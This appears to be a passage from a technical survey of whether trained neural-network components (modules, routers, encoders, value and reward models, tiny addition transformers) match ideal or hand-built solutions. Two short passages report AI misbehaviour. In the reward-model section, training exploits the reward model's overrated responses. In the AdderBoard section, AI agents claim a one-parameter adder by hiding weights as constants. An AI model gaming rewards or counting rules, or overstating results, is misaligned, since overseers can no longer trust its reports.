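The two-weight network also shows how high the noise floor from random batches can be. Leave out weight decay, and suppose that each training example gives a target of c plus random noise with a variance of 1. Near the minimum, the product ab fluctuates around c with a variance of roughly

c·η / B

where η is the learning rate and B is the number of examples in a batch. With c = 0.5, η = 0.1 and one example at a time, the typical deviation is about 0.22, nearly half of the target. With batches of 100 it is about 0.022. Weak components suffer more in relative terms. With the same learning rate and batches of 100, the typical deviation is 4% of the target for c = 0.5 and 11% for c = 0.08.

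Engineers usually shrink the learning rate towards the end of a run to lower this floor, but smaller steps require more computation, as do larger batches. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) show in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that, for a simple class of networks, the effect of the noise vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero. But this also means that training these networks with very small steps leads to the same poor solutions as training without noise.

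Developers also stop training large language models long before the loss levels off. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a fixed budget, a larger model stopped while it is still improving usually reaches a lower loss than a smaller one trained until it levels off. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a small one for longer, but even that model is normally still improving when training ends. An informal forum comment, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, concludes that the final weights of a language model are not even a local minimum. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite language models as a case where learning does not converge.

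Stopping training early affects some components more than others. In the two-weight network without decay or noise, with both weights starting at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, a part with c = 0.5 reaches half its target after about 850 steps. A part with c = 0.08 needs about 4,200, because its error is smaller and its growth is slower from the start. If training stops after 2,500 steps, the first part has essentially reached its target and the second has reached only 6% of its own. The second part would have reached its target with more training, but in a finished model it would be hard to tell from a part that weight decay had suppressed.

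### Guarantees for very wide networks

Some theorems do guarantee that gradient descent finds the lowest possible training loss. Most of them rely on width, meaning the number of units in each layer. In a very wide network, many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, so no individual weight needs to move far from its random starting value. Over such short distances, the output is almost a linear function of the weights. If r is the list of errors on the training examples, it then evolves as

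dr/dt = −K·r

where K is a nearly constant matrix that describes how an update for one example affects the outputs for the others. As long as the smallest eigenvalue κ of K is positive, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt), and the training loss goes to zero.

Researchers have extended such results to the transformer, the architecture built around attention heads. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that, with a suitable learning rate and starting point, training converges to a global minimum at a linear rate, meaning the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Such guarantees can require extremely wide networks. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier guarantee in which the width grew with the square of the number of training examples,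 which is 10^24 for a trillion examples. The 2026 analysis needs only logarithmic overparameterization, but it covers shallow transformers whose weights stay close to their starting values.

That restriction makes the theorem less informative about components, because a network whose weights barely move has little opportunity to develop specialised parts such as induction heads. These theorems are also mostly about fitting every training example perfectly, whereas a language model's training text leaves some uncertainty about the next token that no model can remove.

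Zero training loss does not determine how much each component contributes. Suppose two components contribute u and v, and the output u + v should be 1. Any pair that sums to 1 gives zero loss and is jointly optimal, including u = v = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0, and u = 5 and v = −4. In the last case, the second component only cancels the excess from the first. Gradient descent changes u and v by equal amounts, so the difference between their starting values determines which pair it reaches. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) cites a proof that connected families of weight settings can minimize the loss, so this freedom is not limited to toy examples.

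A few theorems apply to individual components. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer trained to imitate a "teacher", a fixed model that supplies the correct answers, recovers all the teacher's core components. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that a transformer layer learns to perform one step of a particular learning algorithm on the examples in its input. The proof establishes that the slope of the loss is large whenever the loss is well above its minimum, so training cannot stall early.

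In both cases the researchers chose a task whose structure matches the architecture, so there is little doubt about what each part should do. Such proofs show that excellent components are possible, but not how often ordinary tasks meet these conditions.

### When is the loss free of traps?

A trap, or spurious local minimum, is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, even though a better setting exists. Several results from 2026 clarify when traps occur and whether removing them is enough.

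Huang and colleagues trained a student network with one layer of ReLU units to imitate a teacher with 17 such units. A student of the same size can match the teacher exactly, but only 13% of 10,000 random starts led to a perfect match. In the other runs, one or more student units usually pointed away from the direction they should have matched. The remaining units adjusted to offset the resulting error until the gradient was zero for every unit, so training no longer moved the misaligned ones.

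Spare units made training much more likely to reach the perfect solution. With one extra unit, 59% of starts reached it, and with two, 99.6% did. A separate comparison in the same work gives 64% and 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent, so it is uncertain how much the second spare unit helps. One extra unit eliminated the traps with a single misaligned unit, but some traps with two or more misaligned units remained.

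Similar final losses from different random starts do not rule out such defects in larger networks. The comment *a few thoughts on hyperparams* argues, without measuring it, that a network might form many structures, each with some probability, and that the total would be about the same every time. If 10,000 structures each had a 50% chance of forming, almost every run would form between 4,850 and 5,150 of them, but two runs could differ in about half of the individual structures.

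Extra width does not remove every trap. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with three ReLU units for which traps remain however many units the student has. This does not contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, who used a different teacher and counted how often training fell into traps. The construction shows only that traps exist.

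Zimmermann and colleagues also found that adding a learned linear connection straight from input to output can remove traps. A ReLU unit's output equals ½|z| + ½z, where z is its input. Without this skip connection, the units must fit both terms at once. The connection can take over the linear term, ½z, so that the units only have to fit the rest. The researchers prove that this removes all traps with non-negative output weights, provided that the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the inputs follow a normal distribution, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's units respond to directions in a single plane.

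They also prove that at any local minimum with non-negative output weights, even a bad one, every unit that contributes to the output responds only to input directions that affect the teacher's output. Training may still leave a unit tuned to the wrong combination of those directions.

A loss landscape without bad local minima can still be very hard to descend. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs step by step in a branching structure. They prove that if such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum that uses the smallest possible weights for its output is a global minimum. But these networks can also represent parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of input bits are 1, and gradient descent cannot in general learn parity functions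 in a reasonable number of steps.

The obstacle appears to be a very flat saddle. In the two-weight network, moving a distance d from the saddle at zero lowers the loss by an amount proportional to d². Furman and colleagues prove that at a half-learned solution for n-bit parity, moving the same distance lowers the loss by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). For 32 bits and d = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. Changing any single part barely lowers the loss until many of the others are in place.

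Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, found a similar gap in reinforcement learning, where training rewards correct final answers instead of supplying the right next token. Their model was a table with one entry for each situation, and its task was to keep a running product of the symbols in its input. When every position had its own entries and the inputs were uncorrelated, a sequence of single-entry changes led from any table to a perfect one without lowering the reward. Traps appeared when positions had to share entries or when the inputs were correlated.

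Even where no traps existed, a method that set each entry to its best value given all the others often failed. Many tables earn the same reward, and the method did not move between equally good tables, so it could not reach those from which further improvement was possible. Replacing 2% of the entries at random every ten rounds largely fixed this for several tasks. A small transformer also needed disruption. Without an unusually strong incentive to keep its choices varied, it stayed at chance on inputs of eight symbols in every run. With that incentive and a gradual increase in difficulty, five of eight runs passed 95% accuracy on one version of the task and three of eight on another.

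## Do components given a job by their designers do that job well?

A proof that a loss landscape has no traps reveals little about individual components, because it does not specify what each one should do. Designers specify this for some components. A module may be named "find", a router is meant to send tokens to suitable experts, and an encoder is meant to produce a good code for each input. Researchers can then compare the component's output with the right output, or swap in a better component and see whether the loss falls. They usually find that the component falls short, sometimes by a very large margin. How much this hurts the whole network's performance varies far more.

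### Modules that do not match their names

A neural module network answers a question by running a small program made of learned modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", a find module should locate the dogs, a filter module should keep the black ones, and a count module should count both groups so the network can check whether the counts match. The find and filter modules give each candidate box in the image a probability of belonging to their output. In ordinary training, the only feedback is whether the final answer was right.

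*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such modules do what their names suggest. The researchers used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are true or false of a pair of photographs, and gave the network the correct program for every sentence so that any errors would come from the modules. For 536 examples, experts marked the objects that each module should have selected. The researchers then scored the modules' selections using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones.

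The modules averaged 0.11. The best possible score was 0.89, because the object detector that proposes the boxes misses some objects. Yet the network answered 71.2% of questions correctly, close to the 71.7% that a comparable network without modules reached.

The count module's design caused much of the problem. In this version it could use the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could find the dogs, pick out the black ones and count them without help from other modules. In one example it correctly counted three, although the find module had given most boxes meaningless probabilities.

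When the researchers replaced this module with a plain sum of the probabilities, F1 rose to 0.28 but accuracy fell to 68.4%. A sum has no weights of its own, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the probabilities. But when the count is too low, the gradient is the same for every box's probability, so it doesn't indicate which dog the find module missed.

The researchers raised F1 to 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7%, by using a counter that discounts overlapping boxes, training find and filter beforehand on questions with labelled boxes, and hiding the words that each module was not supposed to use. Without the last change, a module meant to find llamas could also use the word "eating" from the rest of the sentence. In one image it missed every llama, presumably because none of them was eating.

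Better modules were therefore possible, but on this task they came with slightly worse answers. There was no such trade-off in a second experiment, which used DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages. Extra training on the modules' own outputs cut their error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The network therefore didn't need poor modules to answer well, but improving them made little difference to its answers.

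How well a module worked also depended on the object. The find module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but only 0.29 on barbells and 0.05 on safety pins. Rare objects affect the loss on few examples, so they contribute little to the module's gradient. However, small objects are also harder to detect and label.

### Modules that should divide the work

In a module network, the program tells each module when to run. Many other designs leave the modules to divide the work during training. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested how well that goes by constructing tasks with a known ideal division. In the simplest, each example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that selects one of R rules. The right answer is

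y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. The network has R modules and blends their outputs in proportions p_m:

ŷ = Σ p_m · ŷ_m

Ideally, each rule would activate a single module, and no two rules would share one.

The researchers trained about 20,000 models on between 2 and 32 rules, including versions built from attention heads and from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Some models learned the proportions from the whole input, and some from the rule label alone. In others, the researchers fixed the proportions so that every rule had its own module. They also trained networks without modules for comparison.

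The models with a fixed assignment performed best in most of the comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Models that learned the assignment from the whole input did only slightly better than the undivided networks. Some of their modules went unused while others covered several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules rose. Models that learned the assignment from the rule label alone did somewhat better, but still worse than those with a fixed assignment.

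All these modular networks could have specialised perfectly. Mittal and colleagues prove that a network with enough capacity that learns its proportions can reproduce the fixed assignment exactly, for instance by copying the rule label. Training did not find this solution, although it had a lower loss. Overfitting cannot explain the failure, since every training step used new data.

The gradient suggests one reason. Like the score of an expert that ran, a module's score is corrected only to the extent that the module's output differs from the blend. Early in training the modules compute similar things, so this difference is small and the proportions in the blend barely change. As long as every module has the same share of every rule, they all receive the same mixture of corrections and stay similar. Small random differences eventually make the modules diverge, but they can also put one module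 ahead on two rules and leave another with none.

The experiment is limited because Mittal and colleagues used generic settings for all the models instead of tuning each design, and because their rules were very simple. The models with a fixed assignment also learned faster, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Routers against better routes

Routers in language models have to solve the same kind of assignment problem without rule labels and with far more experts. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's choice was close to uninformative on fragile tokens, where the choice of experts matters most. Yoon and colleagues found that the best sampled route beat the router's on these tokens by 11.4 percentage points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. In the last layers of three other models, the gap ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points. OLMoE's router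 did best, and its choice was among the top ten of 33 on 59% of fragile tokens.

Retraining the router helped only a little. On the same solutions as before, it chose the best route in the set for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. The average gap to the best route rose slightly, from 19.2 to 21.9 points, though the set of fragile tokens also changed a little. Either a single matrix cannot close most of the gap, or many of the better routes can be identified only in hindsight.

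*Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) suggests that the best expert can be identified only in hindsight. A router chooses the experts and decides how much each chosen expert's output counts. Li left the choice alone and studied the weighting. For each of 128 samples from OLMoE, Li gave all the weight to each of the eight chosen experts in turn. The expert with the router's highest score was the best one in 17.2% of samples (22), compared with the 12.5% (16) expected from random picks, a difference that could be luck. The test is also harsh, because the router's scores are meant for blending, and an expert can deserve a large share of a blend without being the best on its own.

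Li then tried to predict the best expert from information that the network has when it computes the blend. These predictors failed on new data, and so did one that was also given the text that came next. The gradient from the loss picked out the best expert 50.4% of the time, but a router can't use that gradient because computing it requires the right answer. If nothing available in advance predicts the best expert, missing it is only weak evidence that the router does its job badly.

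Li had more success training a small network to reweight the chosen experts, with the rest of the model frozen. After training on equal amounts of Wikipedia articles and general web pages, the network cut the loss by 0.194 on the articles but by only 0.005 on the web pages. A version trained on Wikipedia alone worsened predictions on web pages. The large gain therefore seems to come mostly from adapting to encyclopedia articles. On varied text, which is probably closer to what OLMoE originally learned from, this method barely improved on the existing weights.

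*Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) proves that picking the best set of experts is NP-hard in general, even with perfect information, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The paper explains that routers instead score each expert separately and run those with the highest scores. Suppose the ideal output is (2, 1), two experts both output (1, 0) and a third outputs (0, 1). If the score measures how well each expert matches the target, the two identical experts get 2 each and the third gets 1. The router picks the identical pair, which can produce only the first coordinate. Either of them could be combined with the third expert to match the target exactly.

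### Routers against random ones

A router that doesn't find the best route might still be much better than no learned router. Several groups have tested this by replacing the router with something that does not learn. As early as 2021, *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* included a design that randomly assigns each token in the vocabulary to an expert and never changes the assignment.

In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained versions of a small language model with eight experts per layer, two of which ran on each token. One version had an ordinary router. Another had a router with random weights that training never changed. A third had no router and used a few entries of the token's vector as the experts' scores. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

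| How the model selected experts | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|
| Learned router | 26.7 |
| Frozen random router | 27.0 |
| Entries of the token's vector | 27.4 |
| New random choice every time | 34.6 |
| No experts (ordinary network) | 33.6 |

The frozen router did almost as well as the learned one, while making new random choices removed the benefit of having experts. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) also reports that frozen routers almost matched learned ones and that constantly changing routers did worse. Even a frozen random matrix gives similar vectors similar scores, so each expert sees a consistent group of tokens and can specialise in it. The layers before the router can also adjust the vectors to suit the frozen weights.

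Routing still matters once training is over. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) reports that performance dropped quickly when researchers replaced several consecutive routers in a trained image model with random ones. By then the experts had specialised in the tokens that the old routers sent them. A random routing rule can therefore work well if it stays in place throughout training, but the same rule would be harmful if installed afterwards. Much of a router's apparent quality comes from the parts around it having adapted to it.

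Mohamud and colleagues' comparison may understate what learning can add. They trained without a load-balancing term, and the learned router sent an average of 45.3% of a layer's tokens to its busiest expert, which leaves some experts underused. Their models were also small by current standards, but at that scale, training the router's weights contributed very little.

### Sub-networks that train together

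A part that can do a whole task when trained alone sometimes can't when it is trained alongside another. *Collaboration between parallel connected neural networks* (He, 2022) demonstrates this with two small networks that classify handwritten digits, each with about 39,760 adjustable parameters. Trained separately, they reached accuracies of 97.6% and 97.5%. Trained together from the start, with their outputs added, they reached 97.8% as a pair. But when each network from that pair was tested by itself, one was right 81.1% of the time and the other only 10.2%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

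Addition makes this possible. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the two networks give these scores:

| Digit | First network | Second network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The first network's answer is 2 and the second's is 3, but the sum of their outputs gives the right answer. For 740 of the 9,777 test images that the pair classified correctly, both networks were wrong on their own. In another pair, the two networks were never both right about the same image, yet the pair still reached 97.8% accuracy.

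Joint training may have slightly lowered the pair's accuracy. When the same two networks trained separately first and then together, the pair reached 98.05%, and its members scored 97.5% and 90.1% alone at that point. The difference from 97.8% is 28 images out of 10,000, and He reports only one of three runs for each procedure. Two networks of identical design reached almost the same joint accuracy either way, 98.17% and 98.16%. The evidence that joint training made the pair less accurate is therefore weak, but the individual networks clearly got worse at working alone.

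The consequences can be more serious in a multimodal network, which combines different kinds of input, such as pictures and sound. Each kind of input usually has its own encoder, and the network merges the encoders' outputs. If the sound encoder learns faster and sound alone is enough to make the error small, gradient starvation leaves the whole picture encoder under-trained.

Unlike the digit classifiers, such an encoder may have to work alone in use, for instance when a microphone breaks. One remedy is to give each encoder its own prediction loss, so that it still receives a training signal when the other encoder is right. Like the extra training that Subramanian and colleagues gave their modules, this changes the objective to include how well each component performs.

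### Encoders that replace a search

Some components exist to save computation. A variational autoencoder is a model of data in which a decoder turns a short code z into an output such as an image. Training it requires knowing which codes could have produced each training image x. Searching for the best answer separately for every image is slow, so an encoder learns to estimate it in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all the images.

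The encoder's answer is a probability distribution q over codes. Training raises a quantity ℒ(q), which never exceeds log p(x), the log of the probability that the model gives the image. If q* is the best distribution of the permitted type for that image, the encoder's total shortfall splits into two parts:

log p(x) − ℒ(q_encoder) = [log p(x) − ℒ(q*)] + [ℒ(q*) − ℒ(q_encoder)]

The first bracket is the shortfall from allowing only simple distributions. The second, the amortisation gap, is the shortfall from using the encoder's quick estimate instead of the best permitted distribution. To measure this gap, researchers freeze the decoder, start from the encoder's distribution and improve that distribution for that one image until ℒ stops rising. Cremer and colleagues studied the gap in 2018.

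The measurement has an advantage over most tests of routers because it uses the objective that the network trained on. But it compares the encoder with a search that takes much more computation per image, so even the best possible encoder of its size could have a gap. A small gap does not prove that the encoder is good, either, because training also adjusts the decoder to raise ℒ(q_encoder), which it can do by making the right codes easier to estimate.

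O'Neill and colleagues examined the gap in sparse autoencoders in 2024. Researchers use these to break a language model's internal vectors into features, only a few of which should be active at once. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results. A typical encoder estimates the strength of feature i in one step:

z_i = max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

This can be too simple even for three features in a plane. Let their directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ be 120 degrees apart. A search can identify the features in d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃ by looking for the code with the smallest total strength that reproduces the vector. Feature 1 has strength 1 in all three cases, so the encoder needs

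w₁·d₁ + b₁ = 1,  w₁·d₂ = 0,  w₁·d₃ = 0

Since d₂ and d₃ point in different directions in the plane, only w₁ = 0 satisfies the last two conditions. Then b₁ must be 1, and the encoder outputs feature 1 at full strength for every input, including those that do not contain it. Training cannot fix this because the encoder cannot express the right function, so the shortfall comes from the encoder's design rather than from gradient descent.

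### Learned training signals

In reinforcement learning, some components help to produce the training signal for others. A model, called the policy in this setting, tries an action a in a situation s and receives a total reward R, the return. Training then makes actions with high returns more likely. Because returns vary by luck, many methods subtract a prediction b(s) of the average return in that situation, which comes from a value network. The update is an average of

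∇ log π(a|s) · (R − b(s))

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action. Subtracting b(s) does not change this average, however wrong the prediction is. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(a|s) is zero, and b(s) multiplies zero.

A value network used in this way affects only the noise, which is roughly proportional to the average of (R − b)². Suppose returns in a situation average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Without a value network, b is 0 and this quantity is 101. Predicting the average exactly lowers it to 1. A prediction of 7, which is 30% too low, lowers it to 10 and so still removes about 90% of the noise. This helps explain how value networks can predict returns badly and still improve training, as Ilyas and colleagues pointed out.

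Better estimates can still help, since less noise means fewer training steps. VinePPO, a method for training language models, replaces the value network with the average result of several extra attempts from the same point. Some algorithms use the value network's prediction in place of rewards not yet received. The network's errors then no longer cancel and can push the policy in the wrong direction.

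When developers fine-tune a language model on human preferences, they often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on those predictions. Razin and colleagues argued in 2025 that a more accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks a larger share of response pairs correctly, is not necessarily better for training the language model.

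A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose people rank four responses A, B, C and D in that order, and the language model currently gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives the others. If training adjusts a score for each response, the slope of the expected reward for A's score is

π_A · (r_A − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the model's current responses. One reward model ranks all six pairs correctly but gives A 0.51 and B 0.50, so the slope is 0.0025. Another gives A 1 and B 0 but puts C and D in the wrong order. It ranks only five of six pairs correctly, yet its slope is 0.25, a hundred times as large. The less accurate model teaches the language model to prefer A much faster, because its one mistake concerns responses that hardly ever occur. Algorithms that rescale rewards by their spread reduce this effect.

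Speed matters, but a reward model's errors also change which policy training favours. If its scores differ from the true reward by at most ε on every response, the policy that maximises its scores falls short of the best possible true reward by at most 2ε. The bound requires accuracy on every response, including unusual ones that the language model produces only later in training. These may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Because training favours high scores whether or not they are deserved, it tends to push the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates.

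When the objective is learned, even jointly optimal components are optimal only for that objective. They may serve what people wanted less well than components from a shorter training run that had not yet exploited the reward model's mistakes, and lowering the loss further does not fix this.

### Does it matter if a part fails its label?

A wrong label could explain many of these findings. Designers named a module "find" or hoped that each expert would take one subject, but training selected whatever lowered the loss. A component could therefore be bad at its intended job but excellent at the one training selected it for.

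Some experiments support this directly. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares models that learned several tasks with and without an extra loss term that steers each task towards its own expert. Ordinary training spread the tasks over the experts with no clear pattern, while the extra term divided them much more tidily. Accuracy was comparable, though models trained with the extra term were typically slightly better when there were more experts. The digit classifiers also fit the reply, since nobody needed either network to work alone. A value network that only reduces noise fits it too, as long as training has enough steps to average out the remaining noise.

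Subramanian and colleagues tested the modules for photographs on programs that were longer than any in training, or that combined modules which had never occurred together. The modules that matched their names more faithfully did no better on these new combinations of familiar steps, and the least faithful version tended to generalise best.

But the reply does not work where the shortfall raises the loss of the whole network. A fixed assignment of work produced better answers than the division Mittal and colleagues' modules learned, so the modules had not found an unexpected but equally good alternative. An amortisation gap is by definition a loss on the network's own objective, although closing it takes extra computation. Routers are an intermediate case, because their choices raise the loss only slightly on most tokens, and on fragile tokens part of the apparent increase comes from hindsight.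 The reply fails completely for reward models, because predicting human preferences is the whole reason for training one.

It also fails when people use a part for something the loss did not cover. A researcher who reads a sparse autoencoder's codes needs the encoder to identify the right features, not merely to allow a good reconstruction. The task can also change. In a further test on written passages, Subramanian and colleagues trained their network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than". It scored 32.3 with ordinary training and 78.3 with extra training on the modules' outputs. On the usual test questions, the same kind of extra training had added less than half a point.

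## Do trained networks match the best solutions that can be built by hand?

For a few small tasks, people have worked out good weights by hand, so researchers can compare trained networks with a known solution. Networks trained to add ten-digit numbers are as accurate as hand-built ones, but even the smallest trained ones have about ten times as many weights. On some other tasks, training usually fails to find suitable weights, even though they exist.

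A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. A single hand-built network is enough to prove that a function is expressible, but showing that it is learnable requires a successful training run.

### The AdderBoard contest

The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to each train the smallest possible transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters (adjustable numbers) and Codex one with 1,644. He then turned the problem into a public contest called AdderBoard.

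Each entry in the contest has to solve 10,000 random additions that were not in its training data. It must contain an attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input. The surrounding code must be generic, so it cannot pair up digits or keep track of carries. The contest ranks hand-coded entries, whose designers choose the weights, separately from trained entries, which learn their weights from data through a general-purpose algorithm.

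| Model | Source of the weights | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's first attempt | Training | 1,644 |
| AdderBoard's trained leader, April 2026 | Training | 62 |
| MicroAdder, March 2026 | Training | 57 |
| AdderBoard's hand-coded leader, April 2026 | Design | 10 |
| Infinity Machine, October 2026 | Design | 5 |

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes the 57-parameter model, although the April leaderboard lists only an earlier 67-parameter version. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the 5-parameter model, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes, choosing the weights without training. Ganesan submitted it to the contest and gives the previous record as 10 parameters by strict counting, or 6 by a disputed count. Both models got all 10,010 of the contest's test additions right.

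### How five parameters can add

The five-parameter network reads the first number's digits, units first, then a zero, the second number's digits and another zero. Its own output digits follow. Matching digits are therefore always 11 places apart. The network marks positions with a wave that repeats every 11 places, so an attention head can pick out matching digits by their place in the cycle.

One head averages the two digits in the current column, and the network doubles the average to get their sum, s. If c is the carry from the previous column (0 or 1), the network gives each possible output digit k the score

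cos(2π(s + c − k)/10)

The score is highest when k differs from s + c by a multiple of ten, so a total of 12 produces the digit 2. This is modular addition, which researchers have also studied closely in trained networks.

The second head works out the carry from the previous column. It computes (s′ − o)/3, where s′ is that column's sum and o is the output digit the network has already written there. The difference s′ − o is 0 or −1 if the column produced no carry, and 10 or 9 if it did, because the output digit leaves out the ten that was carried. After the division by three, a steep threshold at 1.5 separates the two cases.

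For 47 + 85, the steps are as follows.

| Column | Digits | s′ − o from the previous column | Carry | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 8 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a very different design with 36 parameters. Its attention weights fall tenfold with each position, which converts a string of digits into a numerical value. The network holds the whole sum as one number, subtracts the digits it has already written, and picks the next digit to fit the remainder. Standard 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits, so the design needs double precision. Its creator doubts that training could find this solution, partly because the design's very large scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains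 in double precision.

### Smaller is not the same as better

AdderBoard ranks entries by size once they are accurate enough, whereas gradient descent lowers a loss, and an ordinary loss has no term for the number of parameters. The five-parameter adder would do badly on the usual loss for predicting tokens. If its cosine scores go straight into the softmax function, the right digit scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.81. The right digit gets a probability of 21%, and each neighbour gets 18%. The loss is about 1.54 per digit, compared with 2.30 for guessing evenly among ten digits. The network still adds perfectly in the contest, which uses only the highest-scoring digit.

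The parameter counts also depend on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a reused value only once and ignores fixed position encodings. The 36-parameter adder has 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counts. *TinyAdder*, the code for the same design, includes a 9-parameter version that its creator admits is "pushing the rules". In a later session, Ganesan's agents claimed a one-parameter adder after turning four of the five weights into constants in the program.

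Even Ganesan's stricter count leaves out the 11-place wave, which largely lines up the digits. MicroAdder's count of 57 also leaves out four frozen numbers that set its position encoding and six frozen zeros. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with stricter rules, under which frozen parameters and most stored constants count too (*About the Addition Competition*). The ratio of 57 to 5 is therefore only a rough measure of the gap.

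### How much engineering the trained adder needed

Zarechnev, working with the AI model Claude, started from someone else's 242-parameter design and shrank it in twelve steps. Several of these steps came from inspecting the trained weights. One version could place the ten digits on any ellipse, but training produced almost exactly a circle, so one parameter could replace two. In a 74-parameter version, one matrix row had weights close to zero, and removing it did no harm. In both cases, training had left redundant parameters in place.

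Inspecting a trained model did not reliably show which weights could be shared. Two matrices in one model looked nothing alike, yet a network forced to use the same weights for both still learned to add. Sharing one set of normalisation weights across the network failed at 170 parameters but worked in smaller versions. In the 57-parameter model, a single matrix does three jobs. Zarechnev reports that forcing weights to do several jobs led training to a different method of carrying, in which carries pass along through the output digits. The five-parameter design also uses this method.

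Changing the training examples also made a large difference. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there sum to 9, which happens for one random pair in ten. In a random ten-digit addition, the chance that a carry starts in the units column and passes through the other nine is about one in two billion. Zarechnev therefore began training with 80% carry-heavy examples and phased them out on a fixed schedule. An earlier method used 30% and removed them once accuracy was high. When he tried that method with a larger share, accuracy fell each time the examples were removed, the method added them back, and the cycle repeated.

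All three random seeds succeeded at 74 parameters with the new curriculum, whereas only about one in ten had succeeded at 75 with the old one. Three successes in a row would be very unlikely at the old rate, but they would still happen 6% of the time if the true success rate were only 40%. The write-up reports only one successful seed for the 57-parameter model, and Zarechnev, who posts as evindor, calls the project a weekend's work rather than a real scientific paper. *smallest gpt for addition* (2026) also credits a two-stage curriculum, with no change of architecture, for reaching 99% accuracy with fewer than 300 parameters.

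A better curriculum does not change which functions a network can express, so these improvements are in learnability. Papailiopoulos also attributes the gap between trained and hand-coded models to learnability, since a hand-coded model doesn't have to be one that gradient descent can find. Zarechnev estimated that this requirement increases the parameter count by a factor of 1.43, by comparing a trained adder of 57 parameters with hand-built adders of about 40. Compared with Ganesan's five-parameter hand-built adder, the factor is 11.4. The factor grew because designers found smaller adders, and it could shrink if someone trains a smaller one.

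The trained and designed models also have different architectures, so the factor does not isolate the effect of training. A cleaner test would train the five-parameter design from random starting values. In the contest so far, training has not produced the adders with the fewest parameters. The results give no reason to think that the parts of a successful trained adder are inaccurate, because their combined output is correct on every test.

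### Parity and other Boolean functions

Parity, whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones, is a harder case for training. Transformers can express it, but in practice they fail to learn it. The flat saddles that Furman and colleagues described are one likely reason. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) offers another, arguing that the weights that compute such functions fill so little of the space of possible weights that a random start almost certainly misses them.

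The analysis relies on sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Three functions illustrate it for strings of N bits.

| Function | Question | Sensitivity | Strings with zero sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Is the number of ones even? | N for every string | None |
| First | Is the first bit 1? | 1 for every string | None |
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | 0 unless the counts are nearly equal | Nearly all, for large N |

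Take a transformer with L layers whose internal vectors have D entries. Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough strings, the weights that compute a function with fewer than

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

zero-sensitivity strings have no volume at all. With D = 65 and L = 2, the threshold is N¹¹. Parity and First have no such strings, so they fall below it. Majority has almost 2^N, which exceeds any fixed power of N once N is large enough. Transformers learned Majority reliably in the researchers' experiments, and they conjecture that its weights do have positive volume.

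Excluding First is more surprising, because the network only has to copy one bit. Earlier theories were based on average sensitivity, which is 1 for First, so they could not rule it out.

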